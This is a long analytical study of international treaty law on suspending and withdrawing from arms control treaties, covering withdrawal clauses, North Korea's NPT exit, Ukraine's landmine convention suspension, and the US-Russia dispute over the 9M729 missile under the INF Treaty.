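Governments do not always make clear that a suspension releases both sides. In 2019 the United States announced that it had suspended "its obligations" under the INF Treaty. Xiouri points out that a suspension under the law of treaties would also have released Russia from its obligations towards the United States. If the United States thought that Russia was still bound towards it, the suspension did not follow the law of treaties. She adds that a lawful suspension is not itself a breach, so it gives the other side no ground to suspend in turn.

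While a treaty is suspended, its parties must not obstruct its resumption. Building extra missiles need not make resumption impossible, because they can be scrapped later. Destroying production records, or rebuilding permitted missiles so that inspectors could no longer tell them apart from prohibited ones, would make resumption harder. The duty ends when the treaty ends, because there is nothing left to resume.

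The rights that Article 70 preserves after termination can include debts. If B had promised to pay for each launcher that A dismantled, B would still owe the money for those dismantled before termination. A would not get its launchers back, however. If a treaty is instead found to have been void from the start, a party may ask the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without it.

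### Whether the procedure binds states outside the Convention

The United States is not a party to the Convention, so these steps bind it only if they are customary law. In the Danube case, the usual starting point on this question, the International Court of Justice recorded that Hungary and Slovakia both accepted that Articles 65 to 67, "if not codifying customary law, at least generally reflect customary international law". The Court added that the articles contain procedural principles based on a duty to act in good faith.

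The Court was reporting what the two sides agreed on, not ruling that the whole procedure is custom, and it did not examine how states had behaved. It then quoted its 1980 opinion on an agreement between Egypt and the World Health Organization, to which the Convention did not apply. In that opinion, it had held that periods of consultation and notice vary with the case, and that the parties should settle them by negotiating in good faith. If custom leaves the length of notice to the circumstances, it does not set a fixed three-month minimum.

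The Court also did not decide whether Hungary's six days' notice was too short, because it found the termination premature based on the timing of Czechoslovakia's breach.

Kazuki Hagiwara argues in *Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prior to its withdrawal* (2021) that state practice before the Commission's work did little to clarify the right to suspend or the conditions for using it. In the few instances he identifies, governments invoked a right to suspend in diplomatic or political documents without showing how they had suspended the treaty. He concludes that the safeguards in Article 65, including the rule that lets a claimant proceed if nobody objects, were regarded as progressive development, meaning new law rather than a record of existing custom. On this view, a state outside the Convention could suspend a treaty unilaterally under custom alone.

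The argument is persuasive about the law in 1969, but it does not by itself settle the law fifty years later, because a new treaty rule can become custom if states come to follow it as law. The older documents also do not mention notice, so they do not show whether governments had to give it or thought they could do without it.

Aljahani, by contrast, argues that the procedure binds the United States as custom. One of his reasons is that the Court has never found any provision of the Convention to lack customary status, but this is weak evidence because the Court may never have had to decide the point. He has better support from Anthony Aust, a writer on treaty law, who thought that the requirement of a minimum notice period may now have become custom.

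Conciliation is the part least likely to bind non-parties. It depends on a procedure that the Convention created, and Syria's refusal of the annex suggests that at least one government thought it could decline that commitment. A duty to notify the accused state, give reasons and allow some time for a reply is much more likely to be custom, because it follows from the good faith that the Court emphasized. The exact three-month period is more likely to be custom than conciliation is, but less likely than the duty to notify.

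Recent practice has not made the rules much clearer. When Ukraine sought to suspend the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* found little guidance in either the Convention or customary law. Ukraine was responding to Russia's invasion rather than to cheating by another party to the treaty, so the case bears only indirectly on breach.

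The disagreement affects how to judge the sixty-day warning that the United States gave Russia before suspending the INF Treaty. Under Article 65, the period was too short unless the case was specially urgent, and Aljahani thinks the American government must have treated it as such. If custom requires only good faith, sixty days might have been enough, because the two governments had been arguing about the missile for years. On Hagiwara's view, the United States did not need to follow Article 65.

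Hagiwara reads Russia's own suspension a month later as an *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, a refusal to perform because the other side is not performing, which kept Russia from carrying out the treaty alone. Under Article 72, a valid American suspension would already have released Russia from its obligations to the United States, leaving no imbalance to correct. Hagiwara's explanation is therefore more useful if the American suspension was invalid, or if custom lets a state suspend its own obligations without releasing its partner. Zelenovskaya, Matorina and Fomenko, in *Exceptio Non Adimpleti Contractus and a Problem of Overinclusiveness in International Law*, connect the *exceptio* with a wider problem, the growing variety of grounds on which states may suspend treaties.

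## How withdrawal clauses work and what limits them

A state that uses a treaty's own withdrawal clause avoids the objection and conciliation steps, and most arms control treaties set withdrawal conditions that are easy to meet.

Without a withdrawal clause, a party may have no right to leave a treaty. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. The party must also give twelve months' notice. Helfer describes this rule as an uneasy compromise. Waldock had proposed separate lists of treaties that a party could and could not leave, and he put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee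 concluded that no party could withdraw from it. The UN Secretary-General thought that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties consented.

### The 1963 Test Ban Treaty and its successors

The usual exit clause in arms control comes from the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. Article IV of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give all other parties three months' notice, but it does not have to identify the events.

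The Soviet Union did not want a withdrawal clause. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that it would have a bad effect on public opinion. The British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, replied that the clause should refer to nuclear explosions, which would serve the Soviet interest by restricting the right to leave. His argument makes sense only if a state might otherwise claim a wider right. The signed text does not mention explosions, but its reference to the treaty's subject matter also ties the right to leave to nuclear testing.

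Later treaties kept most of this wording and added to the procedure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers and commits all its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state that leaves the NPT must also notify the UN Security Council and include a statement of the extraordinary events (Evans 2021, *Going, Going, Gone?*). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and doubled the notice period to six months. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never come into force, has the longest list of recipients for withdrawal notices, according to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*.

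| Treaty | Notice | Who receives the notice | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three months | All other parties | Not required |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Required |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Required |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The other party | Required |
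| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Six months | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Required |
| New START, 2010 | Three months from receipt, or longer if the notice says so | The other party | Required |

Writers whom Evans cites say the notice period is meant to give the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay, and to prepare if they fail. Three months is short for either purpose. A government might need that long just to agree with its allies on what to offer.

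### What a state has to claim

Under the NPT, the event must be extraordinary, relate to the treaty's subject matter, and have endangered the state's supreme interests. The treaty does not define any of these terms.

Suppose A wants to leave the treaty that limits it and B to 100 missiles each. If a third state starts deploying hundreds of missiles near A's border, A has a strong case on all three points. If B instead imposes a trade embargo, A's economy may suffer badly, but the embargo is hard to connect with missiles. Writing in 2021, Evans found the same difficulty with Iran, which had repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT. He thought American sanctions might threaten Iran's supreme interests but doubted that they related to the treaty's subject matter.

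Lawyers disagree about how much the wording excludes. The disarmament scholar Nicholas Sims argues that it limits which events can properly justify withdrawal. Tom Coppen, who studied the negotiation of the NPT, concludes that a state may leave if the treaty no longer serves its best interests, for example because the nuclear powers are disarming too slowly. Evans also reads the wording broadly, because no state at the negotiations tried to define or restrict the term. Their silence is good evidence that the negotiators wanted flexibility. But Coppen's reading leaves the word "extraordinary" with little meaning, since slow progress on disarmament is normal.

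### Whether anyone can overrule the state's decision

When the US Senate was considering the Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told it that in deciding whether to withdraw, the United States would answer to "no tribunal and to no authority other than our own conscience" and its own requirements. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) calls this statement "well founded" for the withdrawal clause but does not extend it to the rest of the treaty. If one party accused another of an illegal test, they would still have to seek a peaceful settlement, and the case could reach the International Court of Justice if both had accepted its jurisdiction.

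The wording of the NPT supports the same conclusion. As Evans points out, it describes withdrawal as a "right" that a party may use "if it decides" that events have jeopardized "its" supreme interests. The treaty creates no body to review the decision. In a 2007 paper on withdrawal by states that had violated the treaty, the American government said that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop an exit on the grounds that other states find the reasons frivolous or improper. Sims thinks this is a weakness of such clauses but agrees that the departing state's judgment is final, however partial or faulty it seems to others. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) similarly describes exit under withdrawal clauses in general as a fundamentally unilateral act that needs nobody's approval.

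Lawyers call a clause of this kind auto-interpretive, from a term that the scholar Leo Gross coined. Schwelb thought even such a clause had a limit. C. A. Cohn's 1989 note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes him as denying that the parties could have meant to adopt "the anarchic idea of the unfettered right" of a state to free itself from a treaty. The state decides for itself, but it must do so in good faith. Cohn agrees, arguing that the clause needs boundaries consistent with the rest of international law.

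In practice, good faith means that the stated reason for withdrawing must be the real one. Suppose A leaves its missile treaty because it believes B has 130 missiles. If A's analysts made an honest mistake, A acted in good faith and its withdrawal stands. If the analysts had reported only 100 missiles, and the government claimed 130 because it wanted to build more of its own, the reason was a pretext. B has little chance of proving which happened, because that depends on what A's government knew and wanted. Guido den Dekker and Coppen therefore think good faith adds only "minor 'objectivity'" to a subjective clause.

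The requirement still has some political effect. Evans expects other governments to accept an exit more readily if it rests on something that has already happened than on a fear about the future. A state that leaves on a weak excuse to do what the treaty forbids risks condemnation or worse.

The harshest consequences of withdrawal could come from the Security Council. The NPT does not give the Council the task of reviewing withdrawal notices, though some writers think that is why the notices go there. The UN Charter, however, allows the Council to impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace. It could therefore punish a state for what its exit makes possible without deciding whether the exit was valid.

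### Cheating as the extraordinary event

The word "extraordinary" makes it less obvious that a state could withdraw because its partner cheated. Under one definition that Evans discusses, an event is extraordinary only if the parties could not have foreseen it or thought it highly unlikely. Governments can foresee cheating, and they often negotiate inspections because they think it possible.

Evans rejects this restriction. During the NPT negotiations, many states suggested that another party's failure to comply could be a ground for leaving, mainly with the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament in mind. Governments have also relied on the clause in this way, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty in 2019 and named Russia's violations as the extraordinary event.

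An exit clause also lets a state cite a wider range of violations than Article 60, which covers only breaches of the treaty itself. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) reproduces the law by which the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The law lists the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or infringement of it. The list shows that Russia understood the clause broadly, but it could not bind the United States, and START II never came into force.

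The withdrawal clause matters most to a state that wants to leave a multilateral treaty because another party cheated. In a 1963 opinion on violations of the Test Ban Treaty, quoted in a paper in Harvard's Meselson Archive, State Department legal adviser Abram Chayes reasoned that each party promises not to test in return for the same promise from the others. He concluded that in such treaties a breach by one party "justifies withdrawal by any other party". Article 60 did not adopt this rule, so a single state that wants to leave permanently has to use the withdrawal clause.

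### Why governments accept clauses that make leaving easy

A government that joins an arms control treaty cannot know what its rivals will be able to build in twenty years. If it could never leave, it might refuse to join, or accept only limits too loose to matter. Helfer therefore treats exit clauses as a way to manage risk. They make it easier for governments to agree at the start, but they also make it easier for them to leave later for selfish reasons. Negotiators try to balance these effects by setting conditions on withdrawal, such as the length of the notice period.

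The risk that leads a state to withdraw need not come from other states. When President Bill Clinton supported a complete ban on nuclear tests, he said he did not expect to use its withdrawal clause. His reason, given in the commentary that FAS reproduces, was that American weapons were safe and reliable and would remain so without testing. This suggests he was thinking of a fault in an aging weapon, which the United States might want to fix by testing even if everyone else obeyed the ban.

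Governments also use exit to gain influence. Helfer cites the United States, which left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined both after pressing them to change. Some states have left to avoid the consequences of their conduct. Germany, Italy and Japan withdrew from the League of Nations before the Second World War and so escaped even its mild sanctions. Partly because of this history, the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

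Helfer sees some value in a state's decision to leave openly. A government can often cheat in secret, so one that announces its departure and lets others examine its reasons shows a kind of respect for the rules. This is a good argument for exit clauses, but it assumes that the state was complying until it gave notice. A state can instead cheat for years, give notice when inspectors come close, and use the notice period to finish the prohibited work.

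### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. In the diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints, the United States did not accuse any of them of a violation, and it described its relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial". It said the danger came from other states and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and from the spread of long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to build defences the treaty prohibited.

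The clause allowed the United States to avoid a breach of its own. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group reported that planned missile defence tests could violate the treaty, according to the chronology in NTI's *ABM Treaty*. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz said the government would postpone or change the tests if it could not reach agreement with Russia. In August, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promised that the United States would not violate the treaty "in any way". The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Wolfowitz announced that the United States would build silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

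Critics doubted that the American reasons fitted the clause. Elizabeth Penney thought the United States could not in good faith rely on the end of the Cold War ten years after the Soviet Union had dissolved, but she accepted that the newer threat from terrorists and hostile states might qualify. Christer Ahlström objected that the American statement was too general, and that the spread of missiles did not readily fall within the subject matter of a treaty on missile defences. Evans finds this second objection unconvincing because missile defences exist mainly to counter such missiles. He has the better argument, because a state could hardly use the clause at all if it had to ignore new missiles when reconsidering a limit on anti-missile systems.

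President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a "mistake", and Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, but Putin did not dispute the American right to leave. The lack of a legal objection supports the view that the departing state judges its own reasons, but it is weak evidence that Russia held that view of the law. Putin said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, so Russia had little reason to start a legal argument that no court was likely to decide.

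### North Korea's two announcements

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, was demanding access to undeclared nuclear material and facilities in the country. North Korea accused the agency of bias and cited joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea. On 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period was due to end, North Korea said after talks with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and argued that it did not have to admit inspectors as its agreement with the IAEA required.

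The dispute eased in 1994 but returned in October 2002, when the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal and would leave the treaty the next day.

North Korea counted the days it had already waited in 1993 toward the notice period. The NPT does not provide for a pause in that period. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, and the 1993 suspension can be read as a revocation. On that reading, North Korea had to give a new notice and wait until 10 April 2003. North Korea's reading would let a state keep a notice in reserve for years and then leave overnight, which would defeat the purpose of the notice period.

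It is less clear whether the mistake, if it was one, kept North Korea in the treaty. Masahiko Asada argues that the NPT treats withdrawal as an exercise of sovereignty, so giving notice is a duty, not a condition of leaving. A state that breaks this duty would owe some form of reparation but would still have left. Kirgis takes a similar view because the treaty words the requirement as a promise to give notice. Under Helfer's general view that a defective exit has no effect, North Korea would still be a party.

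This disagreement comes partly from how the treaties are worded. Under the NPT, a party "shall give notice" three months in advance, which can describe a duty. New START provides that the treaty ends three months after the other party receives the notice, so a state could not shorten the wait by ignoring it. Asada's and Kirgis's reading of the NPT is therefore possible, but it would leave the other parties without the one protection the clause clearly gives them.

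Governments mostly avoided judging North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. In a joint statement in April 1993, the United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether those reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, without ruling on its reasons. In April 2003 the Council responded with a statement of concern. Evans concludes from this and from the American withdrawals that no state has challenged a departing state's right to judge for itself whether events justify leaving. The 1993 joint statement comes close to an exception, but the three governments took no legal step to follow it up.

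North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. After the second test, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1874, in which it demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT at an early date. Evans reads the demand to return as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. But the demand to retract the announcement suggests that the withdrawal might still be reversible. NPT members have never agreed on North Korea's status.

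If North Korea validly withdrew, the other parties can still complain about any earlier violations, but they can no longer rely on the treaty to demand that it end its weapons programme.

### Ukraine and the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Under its withdrawal clause, a state needs only to give a "full explanation" of its reasons, and the clause does not mention extraordinary events or supreme interests. Duncan Hollis, a law professor, thinks the explanation requirement is not a high bar (*Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, Lieber Institute, 2025). The state notifies the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council, and its exit takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. However, if the state is fighting an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

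In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used landmines in Ukraine. The convention delays withdrawal for a state at war until the conflict ends, but the five were at peace, so their withdrawals could take effect. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

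Ukraine wanted the same freedom but was already at war. On 17 July 2025 it notified the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, that it was suspending the convention, which has no suspension clause. In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, considered whether the withdrawal clause might cover suspension anyway, on the principle that a state entitled to leave a treaty may also pause it. He concluded that this would not help Ukraine, because suspension would be subject to the same conditions as withdrawal and could not take effect until the war ended.

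Ukraine could not invoke material breach against Russia, because Russia is not a party to the convention. Hollis adds that even if Russia were a party, Article 60 would not allow a response in kind, because the ban protects civilians. He rejects countermeasures for a similar reason, and also because Russia has no obligations under the convention to resume complying with.

Ukraine's main argument was that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave or suspend a treaty for this reason, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Hollis thinks the argument fails because the negotiators foresaw that a state at war might want to leave and wrote a rule to prevent it. Kolb is more open to it.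 He suggests that Ukraine may not have foreseen facing an invader that used mines while it could not, and that the war might count as a fundamental change. But he concedes that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim under the Convention, and that Ukraine would still have to follow the notice and objection procedure before suspending.

Hollis's argument is stronger because the Ottawa clause applies whenever the departing state is at war, whether or not its enemy has joined the convention. A state that accepts the clause therefore agrees to keep the ban even when an enemy may be using mines against it.

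Several states objected to the suspension, including Switzerland, which condemned Russia's war and its use of mines but insisted that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. In December 2025 the parties concluded at their annual meeting that the convention does not permit suspension, and they called on Ukraine to keep working within it "as a State Party". This was a much clearer answer than NPT members gave about North Korea. The convention states when a withdrawal takes effect, and the parties could apply that rule without judging Ukraine's reasons.

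The decision did not give them a way to stop Ukraine from using mines. Hollis had predicted in July that other governments would be reluctant to go beyond criticism and might tolerate limited use given Ukraine's situation. Kolb worries that some states may now hesitate to join weapons treaties if membership could leave them bound by a ban in a war against an enemy that never accepted it.

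## How the accusation against Russia's 9M729 missile was reviewed, 2008 to 2018

The INF Treaty had the usual supreme interests clause, which required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a compliance body, the Special Verification Commission, where either side could raise a suspected violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The two governments argued about it for more than four years before the United States declared a material breach in December 2018.

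### What the treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. In the previous decade the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members, and the United States had responded by stationing new missiles in Western Europe. The treaty (text in Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987) required both sides to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never produce or flight-test such missiles again. The ban covered ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like an aircraft, with either nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

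By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

Three of the treaty's technical rules later became important:

- The range of a new cruise missile is the distance it can cover in its standard design until its fuel runs out. A short test flight therefore does not make the missile legal. For a new ballistic missile, the range is the longest distance it has flown in a test.
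- If one missile of a type falls under the ban, so does every missile of that type. The same goes for launchers.
- A party may test a cruise missile from land if it does not intend to base it there. It must use a fixed launcher that serves only for tests and that the other side can tell apart from launchers of ground-based missiles.

Under the treaty's wording, one flight beyond 5,500 kilometres would normally put a ballistic missile outside the ban, even if it was later tested at shorter ranges. Russia flew its RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012 and then twice fired it over only 2,050 kilometres. Some analysts called this a violation, but the United States did not. Russia could not avoid the cruise missile rule this way, because that rule is based on how far a missile can fly.

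### How the parties checked compliance

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to confirm the numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first and ten a year by the end. Up to 30 inspectors could stay permanently outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Americans carried out 851 inspections in all, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

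These inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Gray and Costlow (2018) write in *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* that the United States apparently made no real effort to extend them. It is hard to know whether inspectors would have found the 9M729, since they could visit only listed sites.

From then on the two governments depended on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. The treaty forbade each government to interfere with the other's sensors or hide missiles from them. But sensors are less useful for judging a cruise missile's range. A cruise missile can turn in flight and come down well short of its maximum distance, so analysts also have to estimate its weight and how much fuel it carries. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service background study for the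 US Congress, describes this problem.

The Special Verification Commission also fell out of use. It had met 26 times by May 2001, at first mainly to work out how to conduct inspections, but did not meet between 2003 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service dates the last meeting before the gap to 2000. That is probably a mistake, because the State Department counted the November 2016 session as the thirtieth, which means three others took place after May 2001. Gray and Costlow write that the commission stopped meeting because it had nothing to discuss.

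### The first evidence and the finding of 2014

Russia began testing the suspect missile in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in the west of the country. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a House committee in 2015 that the United States had seen the tests from the start but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Testing a missile for ships or aircraft would have been legal.

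The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether it had kept quiet during the Senate debate on New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to protect that treaty. Gottemoeller's account explains the first three years well, but not why the administration waited another year and a half after telling Congress before it confronted Russia.

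In July 2014 the State Department announced in its annual compliance report that Russia had violated its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. It did not name the missile or describe the evidence. *Russian INF Treaty Violations*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, called the finding "short on specifics". President Barack Obama wrote to Putin, and officials from the two countries met that September. The Americans reported that Russia had not eased their concerns, and the Russians complained that they had received no details.

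### Deployment, the missile's name and sanctions

In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that diplomacy was having some effect, because Russia knew that the programme had been exposed and had not begun to deploy the missile. In October 2016 American officials told reporters that Russia was building more missiles than it needed for testing. Russia evidently deployed the first ones that December, so exposure had at most delayed the deployment. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American military officer, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017.

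The United States first named the missile in public on 29 November 2017. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, an official on the National Security Council, identified it in a speech as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8.

Nine days later the Trump administration announced that it would keep negotiating, begin research on an American ground-launched missile with a conventional warhead, and penalize the companies that had developed the 9M729. The Commerce Department imposed sanctions on Russian companies (Hurd and Chachko, *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty*, 2018). The administration promised to drop both the research and the economic measures if Russia returned to compliance. The treaty banned production and flight tests but not research, so the United States could do all this while still complying with the treaty and did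 not yet have to invoke Article 60.

### What the United States said the tests showed

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the fullest public account. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished a full programme of test flights by 2015. Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a missile of banned range that it could fire from a vehicle.

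Each kind of test could pass as legal on its own, because the long flights looked like tests of a missile for ships or aircraft and the short ones stayed under the range limit. But the exception for fixed launchers covers only missiles that a party does not intend to base on land. If Russia always intended the 9M729 for ground units, as Coats maintained, the long flights were violations. The short flights did not show compliance either, because the missile's range depends on its fuel, not on how far it flew in a test.

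The American case therefore depended on the claim that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests. Coats did not explain in his statement how the intelligence agencies knew this.

The United States gave Russia more information about the violation than it gave the public. In December, the U.S. State Department (2018) said the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, details of the missile's range, the names of the companies involved, and Russia's own designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher. The United States would not reveal how it had detected the violation, and Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information in order to find out how.

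Outside experts could not check the accusation while the missile was unidentified. Many suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile that Russia fires from its Iskander launcher. Others thought Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a much less serious breach. American officials ruled out the R-500, and Gottemoeller said in 2015 that the violation was "not a technicality or a mistake".

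### Russia's answer

Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States published its name, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said that its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said in November 2018 that it was an improved missile for the Iskander-M system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

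One flight is weak evidence of the missile's maximum range, even if Ryabkov described it accurately. A cruise missile can fly without a full load of fuel or come down early, and this flight came two years after the test programme Coats described had ended. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher. Russia's late admission that the missile existed also hurts its credibility, but it does not prove the range, and outsiders had only the American account of the longer flights.

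Russia had a motive. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart Robert Gates in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China, which the treaty did not bind. Russia could have left with six months' notice. Coats believed that it stayed to keep the United States bound while it built its own force. This is plausible, but it is an inference about intentions, and Coats presented no Russian document or testimony to support it.

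### Russia's counter-accusations

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. The Defense Department reviewed the programmes and found that all three complied with the treaty.

Russia's first complaint concerned target missiles. The United States tests its missile defences by firing rockets for interceptors to hit, and some of these rockets have used engines from retired Minuteman II missiles. One, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States replied that the treaty bans missiles that a party has tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and that the targets had never carried warheads. Article VII also expressly allows rockets built from older stages for research, within limits such as a maximum of 35 launchers at listed sites. The text clearly favours the United States on this point.

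Russia's complaint about armed drones has more basis in the treaty's wording, which defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift. Some American drones carry weapons more than 500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because a pilot steers it from the ground, which is not very convincing. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, gave Congress a better argument, that drones are two-way, reusable systems, whereas a missile destroys itself. A drone also takes off from a runway and does not need the kind of launcher that the treaty regulates.

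The third complaint was the most serious. The United States had installed a missile defence site called Aegis Ashore in Romania, which became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. The sites use a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that on American warships can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that a Mk-41 on land was therefore a banned launcher. The State Department answered that the land version was a different launcher, without the software and fire-control equipment for Tomahawks. It added that this version had never launched a ground-launched cruise missile, which a launcher must have done to meet the treaty's definition.

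The American reading of the definition is sound, but Russia could not check the software. Earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. The INF Treaty did not require them here, but the Congressional Research Service suggested that the United States might take extra steps to reassure Russia.

Even if the United States had violated the treaty, it might still have had the right to respond to Russia's breach. In the Danube case, Hungary lost that right because its own wrongdoing had led to Czechoslovakia's breach. The American missile defence site in Romania opened eight years after Russia began testing the missile, so it can hardly have caused the Russian programme.

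### NATO's changing statements

The other members of NATO were not parties to the treaty, but the missile mainly threatened them. Their statements became firmer only gradually.

| Date | Position of the allies |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Russia should preserve the treaty through "full and verifiable compliance" |
| December 2017 | The Russian missile raises serious concerns, Russia should discuss it, and the United States is complying |
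| July 2018 | "The most plausible assessment" is that Russia is in violation |
| 4 December 2018 | Russia has developed and fielded the 9M729, which violates the treaty |

In July 2018, the NATO allies based their assessment partly on the absence of "any credible answer" from Russia. By December they no longer expressed doubt, and they supported the American finding of material breach. American officials had been briefing them since January 2014, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would have been.

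### What the Special Verification Commission could and could not do

In 2014 the Obama administration took its complaint directly to Putin and other senior Russians rather than to the commission. Many arms control experts urged it to call a session, but according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute*, Gottemoeller thought a session would not help. On 17 October 2016 the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to Obama, complaining that he had failed to confront Russia. By 21 October Washington had asked for a session, according to Reif's *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (2016).

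Under Article XIII the parties "shall meet" if either of them asks, so Russia had to attend. The commission's sessions were confidential, which let each side show the other material it would not publish. In 1988 the two governments agreed rules under which senior representatives would take turns in the chair and experts would meet in working groups. Houghton (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Over Alleged Russian Breaches of the INF Treaty*, quotes a former American negotiator, George Rueckert, who thought the commission had worked well on numerous problems of implementation and verification. By 2001 the parties had also agreed 16 amendments to the inspection procedures. In those cases both governments wanted the inspections to work and needed only to agree on how.

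The 2016 session took place in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which like Russia had taken on Soviet obligations, also sent delegations. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) records that the delegations discussed compliance, but not what they said. Russia deployed the missile the next month.

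By the second session, from 12 to 14 December 2017, the missile had been named and Russia could no longer deny that it existed. The delegations agreed that the treaty was important and that they would work to preserve it. Russia reportedly still denied having tested the missile to a banned range and disputed that telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, supported the accusation.

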